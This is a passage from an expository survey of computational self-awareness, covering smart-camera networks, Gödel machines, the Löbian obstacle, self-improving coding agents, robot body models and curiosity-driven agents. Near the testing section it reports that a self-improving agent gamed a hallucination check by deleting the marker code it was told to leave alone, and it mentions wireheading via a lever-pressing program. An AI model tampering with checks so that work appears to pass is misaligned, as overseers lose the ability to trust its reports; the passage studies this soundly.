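Each kind of awareness uses computation, memory or messages, so Chen and colleagues advise engineers to include only those that bring a benefit. A node with meta-self-awareness can make this judgment while it runs, by comparing the benefit of a kind of awareness with the resources it uses. The node may then switch to a simpler method or drop that kind of awareness. For example, a camera in a corridor with one unchanging neighbour could stop updating its links to save computation. Deciding when to start again is difficult, because a camera that has stopped recording its sales will not detect that people have begun to take another route.

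Chen and colleagues include this kind of switching in their scheme but had not seen anyone in EPiCS apply it. The cameras only choose among the six strategies. A camera that settles on broadcasting does not use its links but keeps updating them.

Lewis, Esterle and colleagues (2015), in *Static, Dynamic and Adaptive Heterogeneity in Distributed Smart Camera Networks*, treat the choice of strategy as a multi-armed bandit problem. The name comes from a gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and must divide the plays between trying new machines and using the best one so far. Here the machines are the six strategies, and the payout at each step is

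reward = α × utility − (1 − α) × invitations sent

The operator sets α between 0 and 1, and higher values favour tracking over saving messages. In the simplest of the three learning methods tested, the camera usually picks the strategy with the best average reward so far, and one time in ten it picks at random.

The researchers ran twelve scenarios, thirty times each. In six of them, the networks were small enough to test every way of assigning one permanent strategy to each camera, which for five cameras means 7,776 combinations. In four of those six, learning produced better trade-offs between tracking and messages than any fixed assignment. One of the two exceptions was the only scenario that used footage from real cameras, where learning roughly matched the best fixed assignments.

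This is weaker evidence for meta-self-awareness than it looks, because in another test, cameras that switched strategies at random, with fixed probabilities and no feedback, also beat the fixed assignments in the same four scenarios. The most successful learning method, softmax, improved significantly on random switching in only two of them. Much of the gain therefore came from variety, which requires no self-knowledge. Learning does have a practical advantage, since an operator cannot tell in advance which random mixture will suit a building but can set α and let the cameras adapt.

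People set much of this system in advance, including the utility formula, the six strategies, the rate at which links fade, α and the choice of whom to follow. In *Synergizing Domain Expertise with Self-Awareness in Software Systems*, Chen, Bahsoon and Yao (2020) argue that engineers should contribute even more, because standard learning algorithms often work poorly on software problems unless engineers adapt them using what they know about the system.

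### The thermostat objection

A thermostat that turns on the heating below 19 degrees has knowledge of a stimulus and acts on it, so it appears to be both self-aware and self-expressive. Chen and colleagues cannot easily exclude it, because their simplest design for a self-aware node has only stimulus-awareness, and their example is a group of servers that follow if-then rules. Yet they test a self-aware cloud computing system against a "non self-aware" one that follows simple rules.

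It is reasonable to accept the thermostat as self-aware and place it at the bottom of the scale, along with the phone that dims its screen. But a program that might fit on a page could give the thermostat all five levels. A log of yesterday's temperatures would make it time-aware. If it stored the target temperature and could tell which readings meet it, it would have what Chen and colleagues accept as a form of goal-awareness. Recording that the room warms up after it lights the boiler would make it interaction-aware. To reach the last level, it could keep a list of these functions with the power each one uses, and stop the log when its battery is low and the log is not worth the power.

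The levels also specify what a node knows about, but not how accurate that knowledge must be. *Self-aware and Self-expressive Camera Networks* (Rinner, Esterle and colleagues, 2015) describes a test in which six cameras tracked three people through a laboratory, a corridor and a lounge. The laboratory cameras detected between 73% and 87% of what they should have, but the corridor camera detected only 48%. Its errors led the network to form false links between the lounge and the laboratory, which faded as the test went on. The cameras were equally time-aware before and after the false links faded.

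Accuracy can matter a good deal even when two systems model the same thing. *Intelligent Management of Mobile Systems through Computational Self-Awareness* (Donyanavard, Rahmani and colleagues, 2020) compares two controllers that are identical by the five levels. Both keep a processor's power use at a target by changing its clock frequency. Both assume that power rises linearly with frequency, but it curves upwards because higher frequencies also need higher voltages. One controller's model covers the processor's full range, from 200 to 2,000 MHz, while the other's covers only the part up to 1,200 MHz, where a straight line fits better. The narrower model had a mean squared error of 0.003, against 0.013 for the full-range one, and its controller settled in 40 milliseconds instead of 100 after a change of target.

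### What later definitions add

A later definition requires more than knowledge. According to Samuel Kounev, one of the organisers of the Dagstuhl seminar, a self-aware computing system continually learns models of itself and its environment. It also reasons with these models and acts on the results, in line with higher-level goals that may change.

This definition excludes an ordinary thermostat, which learns nothing, but would include one that learns how quickly the house warms up and works out when to light the boiler so that the bedroom is at 19 degrees by seven. That seems a sensible place to draw the line. The definition also requires a system to use what it knows. The cameras probably qualify, though one could question whether calculating the chance of an invitation counts as reasoning.

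The definition still sets no standard of accuracy. A camera with false links meets the definition because it learned those links, while Donyanavard and colleagues' narrower controller does not, because engineers fitted its model in advance and the controller never revises it. Continual learning gives a system the chance to correct its mistakes, as the cameras eventually did, but the cameras in the random layout also learned continually and became stuck in poor partnerships.

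A definition that excludes such cases would have to require that the model predict well and that the system perform worse without it. Both are matters of degree that engineers have to measure for each system and task. Lewis and colleagues' random switching is an example of the second measurement, because it replaces a camera's knowledge of its own results with chance but keeps the same six strategies. By that measure, the knowledge clearly improved the trade-offs in two of the six scenarios where the researchers could make the full comparison.

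## The Gödel machine: changing one's own learning rule after a proof

None of the definitions in self-aware computing sets a standard for how accurate a system's model of itself must be. The strictest possible standard is mathematical proof. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a computer that can rewrite any part of its own software, including the part that decides on rewrites, but only after proving that the rewrite will help. The machine is named after Kurt Gödel, the logician who showed how a formal statement can refer to itself. The design remains theoretical because, for most changes to a real program, nobody knows how to prove that the change would help.

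### What the machine starts with

The machine's first software has two parts. A problem solver deals with the environment and can be any existing learning algorithm, even a poor one. Alongside it runs a proof searcher, which looks for proofs about the machine itself. It works from axioms that people supply, and besides ordinary arithmetic and probability theory these describe:

- the hardware, meaning how each instruction changes the contents of memory;
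- the initial software, including the proof searcher;
- the environment, as far as anyone knows it;
- rewards and costs, such as a penalty when a robot bumps into an obstacle;
- the utility function, which is usually the total reward the machine can expect from now until the end of its life.

The first two items are forms of internal awareness and the others are external. Unlike the 2022 proposal's list, these axioms cover how the machine is scored as well as what the world is like. Software can contain a full description of itself without circularity, and programmers have long known how to write a program that prints its own text. Such a program stores a text and uses it twice, once as instructions and once as material to copy.

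The proof searcher runs short programs that write proofs. It gives each program a share of the time equal to a probability fixed in advance, and doubles the total time in every round. If the programming language has ten instructions, a program of twenty instructions might have a probability of 1 in 10²⁰. If that program would produce a useful proof in a million steps, the searcher would need roughly 10²⁶ steps to find it, or about three billion years at a billion steps per second. Schmidhuber calls the search optimal in its order of complexity because the factor of 10²⁰ stays the same however hard the proof is. He hopes the machine will find a way to speed up its own searcher early on.

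### The target theorem

A rewrite needs a proof of one particular inequality:

u(state at time t₁, switch on) > u(state at time t₁, switch off)

Here u is the expected utility. With the switch on, the machine hands control to the new program at t₁. With the switch off, it keeps its present software and goes on searching. The time t₁ is slightly in the future because checking a proof takes time. Once the machine has a proof, it checks that t₁ has not passed, turns the switch on, waits until t₁, and starts the new program.

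The machine only has to show which side is larger, without calculating either. Schmidhuber's example is an agent whose fridge is empty at 8:00 p.m., half an hour before the shops close. It has no time to work out the best route, but it may be able to prove that leaving now is better than thinking any longer.

Schmidhuber proves that every rewrite made in this way is "globally optimal". The right-hand side of the inequality covers everything the machine might discover if it kept searching. If the machine were likely to find a much better rewrite soon, waiting would have the higher utility and the inequality would be false. The result is narrower than "globally optimal" suggests, because it only compares switching now with waiting for this particular searcher. A mediocre rewrite can pass if the searcher would need a century to find a good one.

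The result also assumes that people can express the utility function formally and that the axioms are consistent. But consistent axioms can still be false. If an axiom wrongly implies that the floor is never slippery, the robot can validly prove that it should run, and then fall. The accuracy of the machine's knowledge therefore depends on whoever wrote the axioms.

The machine can change everything except a few places in memory that the hardware controls, such as the clock. It can replace its utility function, but only if it proves that the replacement is better according to the old one. The six-level optimisation of 2022 had no level for choosing the measure of success. This rule shows how a system could choose one, although people still have to supply the first measure.

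### Why a system cannot predict itself exactly

Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that some true statements have no proof from the machine's axioms. The usefulness of some rewrites may be unprovable in this way, and the machine ignores those rewrites. A separate limit applies to any system that predicts its own behaviour, whether or not it uses proofs. The diagonal argument, which Gödel and Alan Turing adapted from Georg Cantor, establishes this limit in four steps.

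1. Suppose that a procedure F can take any program that prints "yes" or "no" and always predict correctly which it will print.
2. Write a program D that gives its own text to F, waits for the prediction and prints the opposite.
3. If F predicts "yes", D prints "no". If F predicts "no", D prints "yes".
4. F is therefore wrong about D, or never finishes and makes no prediction. Either way, F does not do what step 1 supposed.

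More computing power does not help F, because D reverses whatever F predicts. Only F, the procedure that D uses, is bound to fail. Anyone else who sees F's prediction can reverse it and be right about D every time.

Using probabilities does not remove the problem if the behaviour changes abruptly with the forecast. If D prints "no" whenever F gives "yes" a chance of at least 50%, and "yes" otherwise, F's forecast is always off by at least half. But a learner has little reason to make its own forecasts wrong. Suppose a digit reader practises less the more confident it is, so that a forecast of p leads to a competence of 0.9 − 0.2p. A forecast of 1 leads to 0.7 and a forecast of 0.5 leads to 0.8, but a forecast of 0.75 is exactly right. Such a forecast exists whenever competence changes smoothly with the forecast. The diagonal argument therefore rules out a perfect predictor for all programs,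 but it does not rule out accurate estimates of competence.

Size is another limit. Demski and Garrabrant, in *Embedded Agency* (2019), contrast agents that are part of their environment with agents like AIXI, a theoretical design by Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every environment that a computer could simulate and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. It is outside its environment and has to be larger than that environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that AIXI doesn't consider worlds containing a second AIXI, because AIXI needs more computation than any computer can perform. An embedded agent is smaller than its world and made of the same kind of parts, and its self-model has to fit inside it along with everything else.

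A machine with ten bits of memory can be in 1,024 states. If it uses eight of those bits to describe itself, it has only 256 possible descriptions, so each must stand for four states on average. The machine therefore cannot hold a complete record of its memory at each moment, but it can hold its fixed program text exactly, as the Gödel machine does, because a program's text can be much smaller than the memory it runs in.

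Reading memory can also change it. For example, a processor keeps a pointer to its current instruction, and running a routine that reads the pointer changes it. The Gödel machine therefore first checks whether a piece of memory would change during reading. If it would, the machine may be able to work out the value from its code, but it cannot determine every value this way. Neither the limit on size nor the one on reading seriously hinders approximate self-models. Atkinson's computer used a very small model of a student's memory, and it chose word pairs better than the students did.

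### Trusting a successor

An agent that relies on proof runs into a further difficulty when it wants to build or become a better agent. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this in 2013 and called it the Löbian obstacle. Suppose agent A takes an action only if it can prove from its axioms, T, that the action is safe. A considers building B, which is faster and cleverer but follows the same rule with the same axioms. A cannot check all of B's actions in advance, since B is useful precisely because it will find actions that A would not. A therefore needs a general argument:

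1. B will act only when T proves that the action is safe.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. So B's actions will be safe.

A cannot prove the second step. According to a theorem by the logician Martin Löb, if T proves "if T proves S, then S is true", then T proves S. If T could prove that conditional for every statement S, it could prove it for "0 = 1", and would therefore prove that 0 equals 1. Consistent axioms that include basic arithmetic therefore cannot establish that everything they prove is true. Yet an agent of this kind trusts its successors by proving that their conclusions will be true, as LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* explains.

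One partial solution is for A to use stronger axioms than B, namely T plus the assumption that whatever T proves is true. B would then need a successor with still weaker axioms, so an agent that starts with a hundred such assumptions can approve about a hundred generations. Another is for every generation to use the same axioms, which include a number with no fixed value, and for each agent to accept its successor's proofs only with that number reduced by one. The axioms then stay equally strong, but people have to state the agent's goal in terms of this artificial number. A third is logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016. It replaces proof with probabilities, and a reasoner that uses it comes to trust its own later probabilities. Its guarantees hold in the long run and don't establish how far an agent should trust a particular successor today.

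The obstacle suggests that proofs that a rewrite is useful may be rare when the new software contains a proof searcher of its own. This is consistent with Schmidhuber's theorem, which concerns only rewrites that the machine has proved useful. Schmidhuber expects the machine to prove easily that doubling the speed of part of the searcher is worthwhile. But finding later rewrites sooner is valuable only if those rewrites are good, and a general proof that they are good may need the step that the machine cannot prove. Some rewrites avoid the problem because they don't require the machine to trust any later proofs. For example, if pressing a lever earns the highest possible reward, the machine can replace all its software with a program that presses the lever forever.

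Löb's theorem does not limit approximate self-models, or agents that test their successors and accept some risk of error.

### Testing instead of proving

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known attempt to build a practical Gödel machine. The researchers began with a simple coding agent, a program that uses a language model to read, write and run code. The agent could edit its own program but not the language model inside it. The researchers scored it on SWE-bench, a set of real problems in Python projects, and Polyglot, a set of programming tasks in several languages.

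Each round of the process has four steps.

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A separate language model reads the record of a task that the parent failed and describes one general improvement, such as a better editing tool.
3. The parent makes this change to a copy of its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts ten tasks, and goes on to more if it does well. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

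An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−10(score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + number of working children)

An agent that solves half the tasks and has four working children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. One that solves 40% and has no children gets 0.27, so the system is nearly three times as likely to choose the weaker agent. This lets the system return to lines of development it has not explored much.

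After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20%. On the full Polyglot set, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The successful changes included replacing single passages instead of whole files, and making several attempts at a task before choosing the best. Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with parts of the system removed. The scores below come from the smaller sets of tasks used during the search.

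| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Only the newest working agent is kept | 23.0% | 14.0% |

More than half of the gain remains when the original agent makes all the changes, so most of the gain does not depend on agents getting better at improving themselves. The remaining ten or eleven points are evidence that agents do get better at it, though a full SWE-bench run also cost more, about $22,000 compared with $10,000 when the original agent made every change.

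The improvements carried over unevenly to other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the SWE-bench agent scored 59.5%, compared with 19% for the starting agent. But the agent developed on Polyglot beat its starting agent by only a little over one percentage point when both used a different model.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine favours parents with high scores, on the assumption that agents that code well also improve themselves well. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, they found a correlation of only 0.29 between the Darwin machine's score for an agent and the best result its descendants later achieved.

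Their own system judges an agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. The estimate is the share of all the clade's tests that its members passed. Suppose agent A passes 12 of 20 tests but its descendants pass only 10 of 40, while agent B passes 8 of 20 and its descendants pass 30 of 40. A has the better score, but its clade passes 22 of 60 tests (37%) and B's passes 38 of 60 (63%), so the system will usually modify B. The choice is partly random, and more so where the system has few results. The system also tests agents one task at a time, so it can drop a bad agent early.

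When agents with more tests were given more weight, the clade estimate had a correlation of 0.78 with the descendants' best results. Without the weighting, the gap between the clade estimate and the measure it was compared with was much smaller, at 0.51 against 0.41. With the same starting agent and number of tests, the Huxley machine's best agent solved 56.7% of the 60 tasks and the Darwin machine's solved 53.3%, a difference of two tasks. The difference in computation was clearer, with the Huxley machine using 517 processor-hours and the Darwin machine 1,231. In a longer run on all 500 tasks, the score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. On 207 tasks from a related set that the system had not used, the resulting agent beat a leading human-designed one by one task when both used the same language model.

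Wang and colleagues also prove that knowing the true long-run value of each clade would be enough to reproduce the Gödel machine's decisions. The proof assumes that only the final agent's score matters, that tests are repeatable and that proofs use no resources. In the original design, the machine has one life, collects rewards throughout it and uses up part of it whenever it searches for proofs. The theorem leaves out this trade-off between acting and thinking. Wang and colleagues' own system can only estimate each clade's value from the descendants it has already produced.

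### Letting the system edit its improvement procedure

In the Darwin machine, people wrote the instructions for deciding what to improve, and the agents cannot change them. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, put the program that does the tasks and the program that makes the changes into one body of code, all of which the system can edit. This matters most outside programming, where getting better at a task does not make an agent better at rewriting code. In one experiment, the system learned to predict which papers a conference would accept. It reached a median accuracy of 71% on new papers, while the unmodified Darwin machine scored zero. A Darwin machine that people had adapted to the task reached 59%, but the difference between 71% and 59% was not statistically significant.

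Some of the systems wrote simple models of themselves. One added a component that recorded every generation's score and subtracted the average of the previous five from the average of the latest five. This difference is close to how a learner would measure its own learning progress. It also kept notes, such as one saying that a version had the best accuracy but rejected too many papers.

To test whether such additions help on other tasks, Zhang and colleagues had the evolved agents grade solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. Over 50 rounds, with the improvement procedure frozen, agents with the evolved procedure went from 0 to 63%, while agents with the original one stayed at zero. Part of this gain came from learning to give answers in the required format. When the researchers let both kinds of agent continue to modify themselves for 200 rounds, they ended at 64% and 61%, again not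 a significant difference. The evolved procedure clearly sped up early progress, but there is little sign that it improved the final result. Zhang and colleagues credit the score-keeping and notes after inspecting the code, but they did not test this by removing those features.

They say that their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement. The language model, tasks and scoring stayed fixed, and so did the method of choosing parents in the main experiments. *Red Queen Gödel Machine*, another 2026 system, also changes part of the judging. It evolves a reviewer that assesses each Polyglot solution before the full test, according to *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026). The *Mendel Gödel Machine* has the highest scores, with 78.3% on the 60 SWE-bench tasks and 93.3% on Polyglot, according to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026). It used a newer language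 model, so the figures do not show how much of its advantage comes from its search method.

### What testing gives up

A test score shows how an agent did on some tasks, and chance affects it. The target theorem covers everything that would follow from a rewrite, including all later rewrites. The Huxley machine accounts for some of these later effects by looking at an agent's descendants, but it has to produce and test them first. That is acceptable for programs in a sealed-off computer, where a bad variant costs a little money. A robot near a cliff cannot try eighty ways of walking and keep the best, so it needs a way to rule out the worst ones before trying them.

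But proof would not protect a system from a badly chosen measure of success. In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the Darwin machine to try to fix a fault in its language model, which sometimes made up results of tools it had not run. They had the program add hidden markers to the record of real tool use, and counted it as a fault if the model's own text imitated them. One agent got a perfect score by deleting the code that added the markers, although it had been instructed to leave them alone. The model could still make up results, but the check no longer detected them. A Gödel machine with that score as its utility function could have made the same change after proving that it would raise the score.

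## Choosing what to experience: a damaged robot and a curious agent

A robot can rule out bad movements without making them if it tests them on a model of its own body. In 2006 Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson of Cornell University demonstrated a walking robot that does this. It chooses and makes a few movements, builds the model from the results, and then tests ways of walking on the model. Earlier robots recovered from damage by physical trial and error. Bongard, who had planetary rovers in mind, told Scientific American that a rover doing this "may damage itself further or fall off a cliff".

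### A robot that works out its own shape

The robot has four legs with eight motorised joints, and two sensors that measure how far its body tilts. It starts with no information about how its parts fit together. Its program allows for any flat arrangement of eight limbs, including chains and branching trees, and works in six steps.

1. The robot makes a random movement and records how its body tilts.
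2. The program builds 15 candidate models of the body, each a small physical simulation. It keeps altering them so that their simulated tilts match the recorded ones, and discards versions that match badly.
3. It tries out possible movements on all the candidates and picks the movement for which their predicted tilts differ most.
4. The robot makes this movement, adds the result to its records and returns to step 2.
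5. After 16 movements, the program takes the most accurate model and searches, in simulation, for a way of moving the limbs that carries the body forward.
6. The robot walks in this way. If its sensor readings become unexpected, it starts modelling again.

In the third step, the robot uses its candidate self-models to choose what data to collect. Suppose three candidates predict that lifting the left front leg will tilt the body by 10, 11 and 10 degrees, and that swinging the right back leg will tilt it by −5, 4 and 20 degrees. Lifting the front leg would waste a movement, because the three candidates would fit the result about equally well. But if the robot swings the back leg and tilts by 19 degrees, only the third candidate is still plausible. As in the skyscraper example, the learner picks the question whose answer will rule out the most possibilities, a rule researchers call query by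 committee.

Bongard and his colleagues compared the rule with two versions that chose movements at random. One made all 16 movements before it built any models, and the other updated its models after each movement. All three versions used about 250,000 simulations per run, and the researchers ran each 30 times before the damage and 30 times after.

| | Random movements, modelled at the end | Random movements, modelled after each | Movements chosen by disagreement |
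|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that found the right arrangement of limbs | 7 of 30 | 8 of 30 | 13 of 30 |
| Average error of the best model | 9.62 cm | 9.70 cm | 7.31 cm |
| Average error in the length of the damaged leg | 5.60 cm | 4.55 cm | 2.17 cm |

The difference between 13 and 8 correct runs could be due to chance, but the differences in average error are too large for that. Before the damage, updating the models between random movements brought no improvement, so the benefit came from choosing the movements. Even with chosen movements, more than half the runs produced an incorrect model of the body.

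For the damage test, the researchers removed the lower part of one leg. The robot detected that the leg was shorter and used its new model to produce a different gait that still moved it forward. This problem was easier than the first because every run started from a correct model of the undamaged body and the program could change only the lengths of the limbs. The researchers had in effect specified the kind of damage in advance.

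A robot that does not know its own shape cannot check its model against the truth, but it can measure how much its candidate models disagree. Across the 30 runs before the damage, disagreement had a correlation of 0.425 with the actual error, so it was a useful but rough guide. The researchers used it to select the run whose candidates agreed most, and the robot walked using the best model from that run. A rover would need 30 × 16 = 480 movements to make the same selection, instead of 16, but that is still few compared with the number needed to learn to walk by physical trial and error.

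### Body models since then

According to *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026), robots have two main ways to adapt to damage. One is to learn a new way of moving directly, which often works only if the damaged robot still resembles the simulation from before the damage. The other is self-modelling, which can handle larger changes but needs more data.

Most recent self-models are far more detailed than the 2006 robot's, but the robots do not choose their data. In *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (Hu, Lin and Lipson, 2023), an arm with four joints learned its three-dimensional shape from a single camera. The arm moved through its whole range in nine-degree steps and collected 12,000 pictures. When the researchers fitted a bent link, the arm corrected its model by training on new pictures. Rezvani, Mahmood and Chhabra (2025), in *Robust Visual Embodiment*,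 found that blur, noise and cluttered backgrounds degrade self-models learned from images, and recovered most of the lost performance by cleaning the images and separating the robot from its background.

A robot that shares a room with others must also work out which body is its own. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots*, trained a humanoid to do this without labels. The training relies on the fact that the robot's joint readings should match one of the bodies in the current camera image, but probably none in images from other moments. The robot picked out its own body more than 99.5% of the time, even next to an identical robot in simulation. It used these selections to learn a model of its shape, and brought its hand within 10 cm of a target in 44 of 50 trials. The shape model depends on accurate selections.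 When the researchers deliberately mislabelled 40% of the bodies, the overlap between the predicted and real body fell from 0.90 to 0.52, where 1 is a perfect match.

A self-model can also reproduce a robot's appearance well but misplace its body. In *Analytic Robot Self-Model*, Chen and Tan (2026) compared two models of a simulated arm that differed only in where they placed the joint axes. The axes were estimated from camera images in the first model and from a few measurements of the hand's position in the second. Both reproduced the arm's appearance about equally well, but the first misplaced the hand by 34.19 mm on average and the second by 2.49 mm. On a real arm, half the errors of a model built the second way were below 6.4 mm, while the standard model, even after calibration, had a median of 11.7 mm. A robot that judges its self-model only by how well it reproduces camera images could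 therefore miss a large error, so it also needs some independent measurement of where its body went.

Some recent systems choose what to measure. In *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026), an agent spent its first attempt at a simulated Tower of Hanoi puzzle studying its own hand. It moved one joint at a time, found the white fingertip caps in its wrist cameras, and located the tip of its thumb to within 1.1 mm of its position in the official model, which the agent had never seen. *Learning Soft Robotic Dynamics with Active Exploration* (2025) describes an algorithm that steers soft robots towards the movements whose results their models predict with the least certainty. The system in *Know Your Body* (2026) can also reuse old data after it corrects its body model. It keeps the recorded outcome of each earlier attempt but revises its description of the conditions.

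### An agent that looks for its own mistakes

In *Learning to Play With Intrinsically-Motivated, Self-Aware Agents*, Haber, Mrowca and colleagues (2018) built an agent that chooses its experiences to learn about the objects around it. The agent is a sphere with a camera in a simulated room ten metres square. It can roll, turn, and push or twist any object in view and within two metres. The room contains one or two objects from a set of 16 blue shapes, such as cones and cylinders. The agent has no task and receives no external reward.

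It consists of two neural networks that learn at the same time. The first is a world-model, which learns how actions change the camera image. In the main version, the world-model infers an action from the images before and after it, along with the neighbouring actions. In a second version, it predicts a compressed description of the next image.

The other network is a self-model. It receives the last two images and a possible action, and predicts how large the world-model's error, or loss, will be at each of the next few steps. For step i, it gives a probability pᵢ(c) to each level of loss c. The agent adds up the expected losses to score the action:

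score(a) = Σᵢ Σ_c c × pᵢ(c)

It then chooses between actions with a Boltzmann rule, which makes the probability of an action proportional to

exp(β × score(a))

If the parameter β is 0, every action is equally likely. As β increases, the agent picks the highest-scoring actions more often.

In the experiments with one object, the self-model distinguishes only two levels of loss, low (0) and high (1), so the score is the expected number of steps with a high loss. For example, a self-model that looks five steps ahead might give probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.8 for a high loss if the agent turns towards a cone, for a score of 2.6. If the agent rolls along an empty wall, the probability might be 0.1 at every step, for a score of 0.5. With β at 1, the agent is then exp(2.1), or about eight, times as likely to turn towards the cone as to roll along the wall. At each step, the agent draws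 1,000 random actions, scores them all and picks one by this rule. It then records the loss that actually occurred, and the self-model learns from the record.

During training, the world-model's loss first fell as the model learned how the agent's own movements change the view. The loss then rose, which was a sign that the method was working. It rose because the self-model had learned that objects cause errors and the agent had started to seek out objects.

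### What the curious agent learned

Haber and colleagues compared the curious agent with one that trained the same kind of world-model but acted at random. Another control chose its actions with a self-model, but the image-processing part of its world-model kept its random starting weights. The last column below shows the version that predicts the next image's description.

| | Curious agent | Random actions | Curious, untrained vision | Curious, predicts ahead |
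|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frames with an object in play | 61.1% | 0.40% | 47.9% | 12.8% |
| Forces on objects inferred correctly | 51.1% | 42.1% | 33.1% | 45.1% |
| Objects recognised | 28.5% | 12.3% | 22.0% | 18.7% |
| Error in locating an object, in pixels | 4.36 | 5.94 | 10.14 | 5.94 |

For the last two rows, the researchers trained simple classifiers and regressions on the features the networks had learned to extract from images. Guessing among 16 shapes would be right about 6% of the time, so 28.5% is a real gain, though still modest accuracy. The agent's attention to objects only slightly reduced its accuracy at inferring its own forward motion, which was 95.3% in the easy cases, against 96.0% for the random agent. Its advantage on twisting forces was small, at 43.2% against 41.3%.

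The agent with untrained vision also found the objects, but it was worse than the random agent at inferring forces and locating objects. Good data did not make up for a network that could not learn from the images. The agent's recognition score is surprisingly high, perhaps because the researchers could also take image features from the self-model, which was still learning.

With two objects in the room, an agent whose self-model looked 40 steps ahead learned to bring them together and play with both, while one that looked only five steps ahead did not. Recognition then rose to 39.7%, against 16.1% for random actions. A companion paper, *Emergence of Structured Behaviors from Curiosity-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Haber, Mrowca and colleagues, 2018), found that 20 steps were not enough either. Looking further ahead probably helps because fetching a second object takes many steps that are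 easy to predict.

These results are good evidence that choosing data helps, but weaker evidence that predicting one's own errors is the best way to choose. The random agent had an object in play in only one frame in 250, so almost any rule that led it to objects would probably have done better. The researchers did not test a simple rule such as "approach whatever is in view". They also helped the self-model by setting the boundary between low and high loss so that nearly all errors from the agent's own motion fell below it and nearly all errors from playing with objects fell above it. The agent still discovered for itself which actions lead to objects.

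"Self-aware" in the main paper's title refers only to this prediction of error, and the companion paper calls the same network a "loss model". The network contains nothing about the agent's memory, computing speed or history. But it shows the agent where its knowledge is poor, which the 2022 proposal's list of capacities and states could not do.

### Why looking for errors fails on noise

The rule suited this room because most of the errors in it came from things the agent could learn. But an agent that seeks errors may watch television static forever, because no one can learn to predict the dots and the errors never go away. Researchers call this the white-noise or noisy-TV problem.

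Suppose an agent can practise three activities, and its error on each changes as follows over a period of training. The last two columns give the probability of each choice under the Boltzmann rule with β = 5.

| Activity | Error before | Error after | Chosen, if the score is the starting error | Chosen, if the score is the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling across an empty floor (mastered) | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1% | 24% |
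| Pushing a cone (learnable) | 0.60 | 0.45 | 18% | 51% |
| Watching static (random) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 81% | 24% |

When the score is the starting error, the three weights are exp(0.1) = 1.1, exp(3) = 20.1 and exp(4.5) = 90.0. They add up to 111.2, so the agent watches static 90.0/111.2, or about 81%, of the time. This share rises to 89% once practice has reduced the error on the cone to 0.45, because the lower error reduces the weight of the cone, the only activity that was teaching the agent anything.

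When the score is the reduction in error, pushing the cone scores 0.15 and the other two actions score 0. An agent that always takes the highest-scoring action will push the cone every time. An agent using the Boltzmann rule will push it only 51% of the time, because reductions in error are smaller than errors, so β has to be larger to have the same effect. Raising β to 30 increases this to 98%. The digit reader faced the same choice between smudges and eights.

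Haber and colleagues recognised the problem, which can arise even in their room. If the agent presses an object straight into the floor, the object stays still however hard it presses, so the world-model cannot infer the force from the images. Their second version predicts compressed descriptions, but they were not sure that this fully solved the problem, and they suggested learning progress as a possible remedy.

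### Following progress instead

Measuring progress is harder than the table suggests. The agent needs to know how well an earlier version of its world-model would have done, and a single measurement can be misleading. Keeping copies of many earlier versions takes a lot of memory. Kim, Sano and colleagues (2020), in *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity*, solved this with one extra copy that follows the current model slowly. After each training step, the system updates the weights of the old model:

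old ← γ × old + (1 − γ) × new

The reward for an observation is the old model's error on it minus the new model's error. The researchers used a γ of 0.9995 throughout, which halves the influence of a past version about every 1,400 updates. A long memory makes the agent less likely to give up too early on things that take long to learn, such as those with S-shaped learning curves.

The agent stands in the middle of a simulated room and can only turn to look at things. Spheres surround it. Some stay still or go back and forth, some wander at random, and others act more like animals or people, for example by chasing each other or playing peekaboo with the agent. The researchers tested eight kinds of lifelike behaviour in two worlds, a mixed one and one with three random spheres for every lifelike behaviour.

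In the noisy world, an agent that followed raw error fixated on the random spheres with all eight behaviours, while the progress agent never did. Each agent's score was the inverse of its world-model's final error. In the mixed world, the progress agent's score averaged 7.8 times that of an agent that turned at random, and in the noisy world it averaged 13.8 times. The raw-error agent averaged about 0.6 times the random agent's score in both worlds. The progress agent's averages varied a good deal between behaviours, and the error bars on the individual results cover only the best five of ten runs, so a typical run may be less impressive. People also gave the world-model much of the problem's structure. They supplied the spheres' positions directly, so it did not have to find them in images, and they specified which spheres affect each other.

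The comparison included the rule that had worked well for the 2006 robot, going where several models disagree. Here it led the agent to fixate on noise in seven cases out of eight. In principle, models that have seen enough noise should all settle on the same average prediction and stop disagreeing, but the three networks in this experiment did not. Bongard's candidate models all described one fixed body, so a movement could settle most disagreements between them. Disagreement is a good guide when the thing to learn has a definite answer, but following it is risky if the agent cannot be sure there is one.

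Progress has to be measured over a long enough period to be useful. When Kim and colleagues compared the current model with the version from one update earlier, the two were often too similar to produce a clear signal. The agent that used this comparison showed no particular interest in the lifelike spheres in seven of eight cases.

### Subtracting the error that will remain

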